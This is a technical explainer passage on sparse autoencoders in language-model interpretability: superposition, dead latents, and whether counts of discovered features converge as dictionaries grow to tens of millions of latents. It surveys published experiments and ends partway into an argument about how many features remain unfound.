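# How many features a neural network has: the long tail of rare features and whether dictionary counts converge

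## Features, latents and what it would mean for a count to converge

A feature of a neural network is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in Arabic script, a line of code containing a bug, or a sentence mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, look for the features of language models with sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's internal states into a dictionary of candidate features. These dictionaries can now have tens of millions of entries, and the larger ones have kept revealing rarer concepts. Researchers don't yet know whether the list ends, or roughly where.

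Some researchers want to know how many features a model has because they hope to list them all and check for dangerous ones, such as features involved in deception. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a complete list would support claims that a model lacks certain mechanisms, which no partial list can do.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, and the list is often thousands of numbers long. These numbers are called activations, and together they define an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

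The obvious way to find features would be to look at the entries one at a time (each such entry is a neuron, in the layers where the term applies). This mostly fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look for directions instead. On the linear representation hypothesis, each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$ in activation space, and the activations are a sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each multiplied by its strength:

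$$x = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If slight overlaps are acceptable, the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network that uses these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions is in superposition. The overlaps cause interference, which means that when one feature is active, a measurement along an overlapping feature's direction picks up a faint false signal.

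Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. Three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength $t$, reading along its own direction gives $t$, and reading along each of the other two gives $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both false signals, so two dimensions can represent three features without error when only one is active at a time. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, which no decoder can distinguish from no feature being active.

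Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because collisions are then rare. Many features of language seem to be very sparse. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

Superposition prevents researchers from counting a layer's features by counting its neurons, as they otherwise could. Elhage and colleagues listed this among the difficulties of recovering the feature directions after training, because researchers have to work out how many features there are as well as find them.

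### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its job is to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first computes how strongly each of $N$ units responds to the activation vector $x$:

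$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Here $e_i$ is a learned template and $b_i$ a learned threshold. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the responses, with one learned direction $d_i$ per unit and a constant offset $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

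The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activity, which pushes most responses to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every response and lengthening every direction to match, without making the responses any sparser.

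Each of the $N$ units is a latent, and $N$ is the width of the dictionary. A latent fires on a token when its response there is above zero, and its firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. It equals the sum of all the firing frequencies, so dividing it by the number of latents gives their average firing frequency. Templeton and colleagues report an L0 below 300 for each of their dictionaries. In their check, about 12 million latents in the largest dictionary fired at least once, so the average one among them fired on fewer than one token in 39,000.

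*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) replaced the penalty on activity with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest responses on each token and sets the rest to zero. The experimenter then chooses L0 directly, which makes dictionaries of different widths easier to compare.

Some latents never fire. A latent is usually called dead if it does not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and alive otherwise. Templeton and colleagues used this threshold, and Gao and colleagues adopted it from them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also uses it, for a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on GPT-4o.

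### Width, alive latents and features

Much of the confusion about "how many features" a model has comes from vocabulary. Templeton and colleagues call every unit of a dictionary a feature, so the "34 million features" of their largest run is a width, a number they typed in before training started. It is safer to keep "latent" for the unit of the dictionary and "feature" for the thing in the network that one would like to count, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) does. (Researchers disagree about what exactly qualifies as a feature.)

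The number of alive latents mostly measures how well the training went. In the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% of the latents were dead. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary about half as wide, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4, and only 7% of those were dead. The narrower dictionary therefore had more working latents, roughly 15 million against 12 million, though the comparison is loose because the two language models differ. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes dead units as what follows when a dictionary has more units than the layer has concepts. But dead latents can also result from how the dictionary is trained, so the 65% doesn't show that Claude 3 Sonnet had run out of features to find. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures. They cut that figure without changing the language model, by starting the encoder as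 the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct.

Nobody observes the number of features directly, and a latent may match one feature, part of one, several or none. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes, six features in all. A small dictionary might have one latent for each feature, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary can reduce its penalty for active latents by using nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that a blue square activates only one. All nine latents are alive and have a clear meaning, but the network still has only six features.

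*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) therefore uses a separate symbol, $D(N)$, for the number of discovered features, meaning distinct features that receive at least one latent in a dictionary of width $N$. The question of whether the count converges should be about $D(N)$, which is much harder to plot than the number of alive latents.

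### Power laws and long tails

Features differ enormously in how often they occur. Rank them from most to least common, and write $p_i$ for the frequency of the feature at rank $i$. The frequencies follow a power law if

$$p_i = p_1 \cdot i^{-s}$$

for some fixed exponent $s$, the rank-frequency exponent. With $s = 1$, a feature at ten times the rank is ten times as rare. With $s = 2$ it is a hundred times as rare. Michaud and colleagues assume a law of this form and write the exponent as $1+\alpha$, so their $\alpha$ is $s - 1$. For a made-up network whose commonest feature appears on one token in ten, the two exponents give:

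| Rank of the feature | Frequency if s = 1 | Frequency if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 token in 10 | 1 token in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

Suppose this network has a million features. If $s = 1$, the features beyond rank 1,000 account for 48% of all feature occurrences, although each appears less than once in 10,000 tokens. These features form a long tail, meaning that they are individually rare but jointly common. If $s = 2$, the features beyond rank 1,000 account for only 0.06% of occurrences. The network still has these features, but a dictionary that missed them all would have only a slightly higher average reconstruction error.

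How much one can infer from L0 also depends on the exponent. For any $s$ above 1, the frequencies add up to a finite total even if the list of features is infinite. A modest L0 therefore does not show that the list is finite, since a model could have a few hundred features active on each token and still have infinitely many features. At $s = 1$ or below, the total grows without bound as the list lengthens, so a finite L0 requires the list to end or the curve to bend downwards.

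Rare features also make it hard to tell dead latents from live ones. Suppose a latent fires exactly when one particular feature occurs, and that feature occurs on one token in 10 million. If tokens are independent draws, the latent has a 37% chance of never firing in a 10-million-token sample, and the experimenter would then wrongly record it as dead. In the table, features become this rare around rank one million if $s = 1$ and around rank 1,000 if $s = 2$.

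### Three tests of convergence

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is some idealized set of features which a dictionary of unlimited size would return. If they are right, counts ought to settle down as the method improves. "Settle down" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for another:

- **Width:** wider dictionaries stop finding new features.
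- **Data:** more text stops turning up new features.
- **Agreement:** independent training runs find the same features.

The width test involves training dictionaries of increasing $N$ on the same activations and checking whether $D(N)$ flattens. Published curves usually show alive latents instead. *ELROND* (2026), a study of diffusion models (the technology behind many image generators), gives a small, clean example in a table of six dictionaries for the single concept "monster", all trained on the same 50,000 data points. Width rises 32-fold, from 2,048 to 65,536, while the number of latents in use rises only about sixfold, from 1,497 to 9,228. *ELROND* treats most of the added capacity as wasted, which is fair if the aim is to choose an efficient size, but the table is weak evidence of a limit. Each doubling of width still adds between 41% and 49% to the latents in use, and the last doubling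 adds about the same proportion as the earlier ones.

The width test is easiest to interpret if larger dictionaries keep the features that smaller ones found and add new ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that if a model has indivisible features, a dictionary should recover the most prevalent ones, and a wider dictionary should also recover less prevalent ones. They predict, among other things, that all larger dictionaries share many of a small dictionary's features, and report that their predictions hold for widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector. If the same is true inside large language models, a flat $D(N)$ would mean that dictionaries had reached the end of the list of features ranked by prevalence. But the result concerns the order in which dictionaries recover features,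 and doesn't show that the list ends.

The data test holds the width fixed and adds text, either to train the dictionary or to check which latents fire. No dictionary, however wide, can devote a latent to a feature that never occurred in its training sample. A feature that occurs on one token in 10 million appears about 128 times in 1.28 billion tokens, which may or may not be enough to learn from. In practice, the effects of width and data are hard to separate. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that each doubling of width roughly doubles the amount of distinct data a dictionary needs before its reconstructions stop improving, and that extra passes over the same data don't make up for having too little. These experiments measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary reproduces, and did not count features. But they suggest that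 if one widens a dictionary without adding training data, the curve may flatten because the data ran short, and the result will look the same as if the model had no more features.

Measuring agreement between runs requires at least two dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point or the order of their data. Bricken and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which they trained two one-layer language models from different random seeds, trained a dictionary on each, and paired every latent in one dictionary with its closest match in the other. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The dictionaries clearly agreed but were far from identical. Because the language models differed too, the poor matches could reflect differences in what the models represent as well as in how the dictionaries divided it into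 latents. Even perfect agreement would be little evidence that the dictionaries were complete. If dictionaries learn the most common features first, two with a thousand latents each should agree on the thousand most common features and both miss the rest.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. Comparing runs helps test for uniqueness, and varying the width and the amount of data helps test for completeness, but none of the three tests whether the units are atomic. In the example of the coloured shapes, every run might produce the same nine latents, and adding width or data might not produce a tenth, yet the network would still have six features.

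## What happened as dictionaries grew to millions of latents

In 2022, before researchers could train very large dictionaries, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture tried to work out the right width for one. They trained sparse autoencoders of many sizes on the same activations and looked for signs that one size matched the number of features. The method worked on artificial data but was inconclusive on a real language model. Later groups mostly trained the widest dictionaries they could, and by 2024 the widest had 34 million latents.

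### The 2022 attempt to find the right width

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* began with artificial activations whose true features the team knew. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, and built each data point by adding up about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The team then trained dictionaries on this data and measured how many of the 512 features each recovered.

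Their measure was mean max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each of the $M$ true directions $f_j$, one finds the most similar learned direction $d_i$, and then averages over the true directions:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_i \, \cos(d_i, f_j)$$

Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered nearly all the features. Making a dictionary too wide therefore does little harm if the goal is only to find the features. But nobody knows the true feature directions in a real model, so the team looked for signs of the right width that don't require knowing those directions.

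On the artificial data, three signs helped show whether a dictionary was the right width. First, latents almost never died unless the dictionary was wider than the number of features or the sparsity penalty was too strong. Second, if the dictionary was wide enough, the loss barely changed over a range of penalties. The third sign was how similar each dictionary was to the larger ones, using the similarity measure above with the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. This similarity should peak at the right width, because two dictionaries that have both found all the features should match closely, whereas one that is too small may have merged features that occur together.

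The problem with that last argument is that a small dictionary will also match the larger ones closely if it learns the most common features instead of merging them, since the larger ones contain those features too. On the artificial data, the peak does seem to have fallen at about half the right width.

Conjecture then looked for the three signs in a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, whose activations at each layer boundary had 256 dimensions, and got conflicting results. No latents died, even in the largest dictionaries of about 100,000 latents. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 latents and looked flat at around 32,000. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different latents, so the similarity measure stayed low throughout. The team took the lack of dead latents as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per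 dimension.

One of the three later strongly suspected that the dictionaries had not been trained for long enough, and regretted publishing that figure because many readers had made too much of it. The team had also divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, which weakened it for wider dictionaries. A strong penalty was one cause of latents dying on the artificial data, so this mistake alone might explain why none died in these dictionaries.

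*Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, describes how the same team tried again in early 2023 with a far smaller language model, studying a layer with only 64 dimensions. They also made the artificial data harder by giving it eight times as many features as dimensions and making the feature frequencies follow a power law. This time the plots for the real model looked much more like those for the artificial data, and the team very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. They published labels for a random sample of 31 latents, including one that fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". Even this small dictionary didn't give a clean list of features, since they marked six of the 31 latents as responding, or possibly responding, to several unrelated things.

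### From 512 latents to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activation vectors. They chose a one-layer model partly because it probably had fewer features than a larger model, so fairly small dictionaries might cover them all. They kept finding more features, including rarer ones, as the dictionaries got wider, and concluded that they had not exhausted the features of even this model.

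Wider dictionaries also preserved more of the layer's contribution to predicting text. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction, a dictionary of 4,096 latents kept 79% of that contribution, and one of 131,072 kept 94.5%. They warned against reading such percentages as the share of features found, because with a long tail of features, each further gain requires more features than the last.

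Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic then moved to a commercial model, training three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues described a dictionary they had trained on GPT-4, using a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. The table gives the main runs. The last column is the width multiplied by the share of latents that were not dead.

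| Dictionary | Language model | Width | Training data | Dead latents | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, largest | 6 layers, 31 million parameters | about 100,000 | about 15 million vectors | none seen | about 100,000 |
| Bricken and colleagues, largest | 1 layer | 131,072 | 8 billion vectors | reset during training | not comparable |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | one pass | 2% | 1.0 million |
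| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | one pass | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | one pass | 65% | 11.7 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens | 7% | 15 million |

Later releases focused more on covering many layers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) has dictionaries for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with up to about a million latents at some layers. Llama Scope (2024) covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries of roughly 32,000 and 128,000 latents. In 2025 Anthropic described a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million units. A transcoder predicts what a layer's neurons will output, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. The 30 million units are spread over all of the model's layers, while the 34-million-latent dictionary describes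 a single layer.

Adding latents also generally improved results on measures other than reconstruction. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no questions about properties of text, such as sentiment or language, and checked how well the best single latent predicted each answer. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, wider dictionaries generally did better. The researchers also found that larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. This could be because larger models have more features, or because their activations are harder to compress for some other reason.

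Even a dictionary with 16 million latents missed much of the information GPT-4 uses to predict text. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

### What the loss curves say about the count

Both companies found that reconstruction improves smoothly with scale. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments the training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, the amount of calculation spent on training. The version of the OpenAI work that Gao and colleagues published at a 2025 conference gives a fitted curve for GPT-4:

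$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 \, C^{-0.084}$$

Here $L$ is the reconstruction error, scaled so that always guessing the average activation vector gives an error of 1. $C$ is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Each doubling of compute shrinks the second term by about 6%. The 0.09, called the irreducible loss, remains no matter how much compute is used.

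A second formula is closer to the question of how many features there are, because it gives the error in terms of the number of latents. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries until they stopped improving, and fitted the error to the width $n$ and the number of latents $k$ allowed to fire on each token:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

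In the second exponential, the fit gives $\eta = -0.085$ and $\zeta = -1.32$. In the first, it gives $\gamma = -0.042$, $\beta_n = -0.017$, $\beta_k = 0.26$ and $\alpha = -0.50$. The formula looks complicated, but once one fixes $k$ it becomes a power law plus a constant. With 32 latents firing per token it is

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49 \, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

At a width of 131,072, the first term is 0.22 and the total error is 0.42. Doubling the width cuts the first term by 11%, so halving that term takes about 70 times as many latents. Allowing more latents to fire makes the curve steeper and lowers the constant.

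The formula has no term for the number of features, and its constant does not mark a point at which they run out. Extrapolated far beyond the data, the formula predicts an error within 0.01 of the constant at about 24 trillion latents, where the error is still falling.

The constant surprised Gao and colleagues because an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. They kept it because the curves fitted much better with it, and guessed that it came from unstructured noise in the activations. Whatever the cause, a bend in the loss curve isn't enough to show that the dictionary is close to complete.

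Error that keeps falling as dictionaries grow doesn't show that there are more features to find, because extra latents can reduce the error even when there are none. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on 768-dimensional random noise, which has no features, and the error still fell as a power law in width. With more directions to choose from, one of them is likely to lie closer to any given vector. The exponent was only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small, whose activations have a similar number of dimensions. The steeper curve for GPT-2 small is good evidence that real activations have structure that dictionaries can use.

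An infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction. It could then reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, but it would have no interesting structure. For this reason, Gao and colleagues say that comparing the error of dictionaries with different widths isn't really fair.

The loss also gives little weight to rare features, as the made-up network with $s = 2$ showed. So the loss could level off long before the count does, or keep falling after the count has stopped growing.

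### Whether dead latents show that the features ran out

The dead latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries look like more direct evidence. Their share rose from 2% to 35% to 65% as the dictionaries grew, as one would expect if the model had about 12 million features and the remaining latents had nothing to represent. In Conjecture's artificial data, latents did start to die once they outnumbered the features.

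The main problem with this reading is that the number of alive latents kept growing. If the 35% dead share at 4 million latents had meant that the features were running out, the layer would have had about 2.7 million of them, but the next dictionary had 11.7 million alive latents. Each doubling of width added about 63% to the number of alive latents, both from the first dictionary to the second and from the second to the third. Three points with rounded percentages can't establish a law, and some of the additional latents may have been fragments of features that the smaller dictionaries already had. Still, the growth per doubling didn't slow, though it should have if the count were approaching a ceiling.

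The way Anthropic chose its training runs might also have produced more dead latents in wider dictionaries. The compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues looked for the combination that gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They found that as compute increased, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps, and they used this analysis to set the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run. A wide dictionary trained this way gets less training data per latent than a narrow one. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents.

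Gao and colleagues provide the clearest test, because they changed the training method while holding the language model and the dictionary width fixed. They trained dictionaries with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, and up to 90% of the latents died without countermeasures. With the two remedies described earlier, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. The extra loss term, which trains a few hundred silent latents at a time, left almost none dead by the end. GPT-2 small had the same features throughout, so the 90% can't have measured how many it had.

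For the same reason, the low dead share for GPT-4 doesn't show that the model has 15 million features. The extra loss gives idle latents something to do, and the job may be a small piece of a feature that another latent already covers. It also affects how rarely a latent can fire. Gao and colleagues point out that one firing in 10 million tokens is in some sense the minimum, because the training procedure treats anything rarer as dead and pushes it to become active. (The 10-million-token test makes errors of its own with very rare features.)

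Bricken's team had the opposite problem, latents that were alive but seemed to represent nothing. To revive dead latents, the team reset them at four points in training. Each latent that had not fired for about 100 million activation vectors was changed to match an input that the dictionary was reconstructing badly. Many latents still ended up in what the team calls the ultralow density cluster, firing about once in 10 million tokens. Almost none of these were interpretable. The team thinks they are an artifact of training, partly because longer training killed more of them. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents belonged to such a cluster, and nearly all of those detected the same direction. Counting his alive latents as features would therefore have more than doubled the total.

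Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that dead latents are a basic failure of the training method. They start from the ReLU, which outputs zero when a latent's input is negative. A small change to the latent's weights then makes no difference, so training has no signal by which to improve it. In what they call feature starvation, a latent whose input is negative on every example stays dead, even if the network has a feature it could have represented.

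They think similar feature directions make the problem much worse. If two features point in almost the same direction, a small change in the activations can change which of them gives the sparsest explanation. The best set of active latents then changes abruptly, and a single-layer encoder has trouble tracking it.

To test this, Chaudhry and colleagues made artificial data from 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. They built each direction $d_j$ by mixing a random direction $u_j$ of its own with a direction $v$ common to all of them, and then rescaling the result to length 1:

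$$d_j \propto \sqrt{1-\rho}\; u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\; v$$

All the training methods did reasonably well at $\rho = 0$, where the directions are unrelated. At $\rho = 0.9$, where the directions are nearly parallel, TopK dictionaries lost over 95% of their latents at typical sparsity levels. The data still contained 1,024 features, so an estimate based on the number of alive latents would have been off by a large factor.

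This is an extreme case, and the comparison is a bit unfair to TopK, because Chaudhry and colleagues ran every method without techniques for reviving latents, while Gao and colleagues relied on one. Chaudhry and colleagues' own method, which adds a second penalty to stabilize the solution and adjusts the sparsity penalty for each latent, still lost about 41%. But the experiment helps explain why dead latents worked as a guide to the right width in 2022. Conjecture had drawn its 512 directions at random, which corresponds to the easy case of $\rho = 0$. Real features probably aren't so well separated, since Bricken and colleagues found that the directions in their dictionaries formed tight clusters of related latents.

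Dead latents would be much better evidence of a limit if the number of alive latents stayed the same across several dictionary widths, even after serious attempts to revive the rest and enough training for each dictionary to converge. OpenAI largely solved the problem of dead latents, but it didn't have enough compute to train its 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence, so it couldn't include that dictionary in a consistent series with the narrower ones. The Claude 3 Sonnet series has three widths, but its training was less successful than OpenAI's at keeping latents alive.

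## How rare a concept can be and still get its own latent

One can list things the model knows about and check how many have a latent, instead of counting latents. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet and found that whether a concept has a latent depends closely on how often it appears in text. This gives a rule of thumb for how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for a concept of a given rarity. Chris Olah of Anthropic went further and argued that the model probably has at least a hundred times more features than the largest dictionary found, but this claim is much less well supported.

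### Looking up concepts in a dictionary

Templeton and colleagues looked up each concept in three steps:

1. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
2. They took the five latents that fired most strongly and had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to.
3. A human rater read the five explanations and judged whether any of them gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

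The rater sometimes had to make fine distinctions. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count as a Feynman latent, but one for mid-20th-century physicists and "especially" Feynman would just barely count.

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But in a dictionary of 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found, and that larger dictionaries might extract them.

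### The frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods (fruits and vegetables) had latents, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They favoured concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and included some that were much more common than others. They counted how often each name appears in text resembling the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appear often in this text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or not at all did not.

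The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts in all four categories. There was no sharp cutoff, so the researchers compared the dictionaries by the frequency at which a concept is 50% likely to have a latent. This threshold was similar across the categories. In each dictionary, it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, which is about one token in a million for the smallest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the largest.

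When the researchers rescaled each dictionary's curve by its number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided. If $f$ is how often a concept appears per token, then approximately

$$P(\text{the concept has a latent}) = g(f \times N_{\text{alive}})$$

where $g$ is a single S-shaped curve, plotted against the logarithm of its input, that reaches 50% slightly before the input reaches 1. The three dictionaries thus seem to follow one rule, although they had very different shares of dead latents. Their widths would have predicted the thresholds less well.

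A concept at the threshold for getting its own latent is very rare. The alive latents in the largest dictionary fire, on average, up to about 300 times as often as it appears.

Templeton and colleagues inferred that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. This is a long extrapolation, because the three dictionaries cover a 12-fold range of alive latents and a billion is about 85 times the number in the largest. The researchers also speculated that the pattern might be connected to Zipf's law, the power law with $s = 1$.

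### Weaknesses in the measurement

The frequencies come from searching for each name with a space on either side. As Templeton and colleagues point out, this wrongly counts many uses of "lead" as mentions of the element. It also misses names followed by a comma, plurals such as "bananas", and mentions in other languages, although many of the latents respond to a concept in several languages. If a better search found twice as many mentions of everything, all three thresholds would double, so the close match between the thresholds and one over the number of alive latents could be partly luck. But the same errors affect all three dictionaries, so they probably don't explain why the threshold falls as the number of alive latents grows.

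The experiment used concepts with one-word names, which made it feasible to count them by searching for the word. This excluded many of the features that researchers care most about, such as sarcasm and deception. The same threshold might apply to those features, but the experiment provides no evidence on this.

The lookup procedure can also miss latents. Up to 300 latents fire on an average token, and the rater saw explanations of only the five strongest. A borough's latent would count as missing if it ranked sixth or lower, or if it fired only on an earlier part of the name. So the true share of boroughs with a latent could be higher than 60%.

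Errors in the other direction are also possible, because a larger dictionary offers more chances for an accidental match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, in dictionaries for images, scores for matching latents to labelled concepts rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents even when the dictionary was untrained. This is probably less of a problem for Templeton and colleagues, who considered five latents per concept regardless of dictionary size and required an explanation that named the concept.

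A successful lookup doesn't show that the latent fires whenever the concept comes up. In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, an informal collection of early results, Anthropic researchers tried to measure this by having a language model search 160,000 snippets of text (about 20 million tokens) for four concepts that had latents. They found too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent, which shows how hard it is to check latents for rare things. The latents for the other three concepts didn't match them perfectly, and there was some evidence that several latents together covered each broad topic.

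The number of alive latents in the largest dictionary is uncertain, because the 10-million-token test would wrongly count as dead about 43% of latents that fire on average once in 12 million tokens. If many latents are this rare, the dictionary had more alive latents than the 12 million used to rescale its curve.

### Rare for the model or rare for the dictionary

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations for text very similar to the model's own training data, so a concept that was rare in one dataset was usually rare in the other. A missing latent therefore has two possible explanations. The concept may have been too rare in the model's training data for the model to form a feature for it, or the model may have the feature but the concept was too rare in the dictionary's training data for the dictionary to learn it. Only the second explanation would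 mean that there are more features to find.

Artificial data shows that the dictionary's training can produce a preference for common features by itself. In one experiment in *Position* (2025), a paper on whether dictionaries learn consistent features, the true features came in groups of different frequencies. Write $p_i$ for the frequency of group $i$ and $N$ for the width of the dictionary. The number of latents that ended up representing the group was approximately

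$$n_i = N \cdot \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly frequency matters. The features of common groups were also recovered more accurately. No language model was involved, so the effect can't have come from a model failing to form rare features.

A more direct test is to change the dictionary's training data while leaving the language model alone. The September 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports such a test for biological weapons. The 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to the subject, and the most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things. After researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training data, they found latents more specific to the subject, including one for discussions of modifying pathogens. Claude 3 Sonnet hadn't changed,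 so the original training data was at least partly why the dictionary had so few such latents.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) got a similar result with physics. They started with a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's small Gemma 2B model and a sample of about 9,000 tokens from physics papers. They used the sample to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general collection of web pages, and continued training the dictionary on that text. For comparison, they also continued training the original dictionary on the whole collection.

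To see which rare terms each version covered, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes as the model's next word. The version trained on physics-related text covered many more of the tokens that are rare in physics papers, and these were often physics terms. Both versions had the same width, so the extra coverage came from the choice of text. However, this method measures which words the latents promote, and a human judge might not agree that each of those words has its own latent.

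These experiments suggest that the threshold depends at least partly on how common a concept is in the dictionary's training data. If so, the estimate of a billion latents applies to dictionaries trained on general text. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, and the experimenter adds enough examples to raise that to once in 10 million. By the rule above, a dictionary with 12 million alive latents would then have a better than even chance of containing a latent for it. But experimenters can add examples only for subjects they already know to look for, so this doesn't help much with finding features nobody has thought of.

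*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a dictionary of reasonable size trained only on medical text can learn all the features needed for medicine. Its evidence is that such dictionaries leave little variance in the activations unexplained. That isn't enough to support the claim, because a dictionary can miss rare features and still have a low average error.

The amount of training data matters as well as its content. Templeton and colleagues point out that if a feature must appear some fixed number of times in the training data before a dictionary learns it, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of features. If the larger dictionaries also trained on more text, some of the change in threshold may have come from the extra text rather than the extra latents. Training several widths on the same number of tokens and repeating the lookups could separate the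 two effects.

### The dark matter argument

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, though they had no estimate of the total. Two months later, Chris Olah gave an argument for a number in the July 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, in a short piece edited by Adam Jermyn. It runs roughly as follows:

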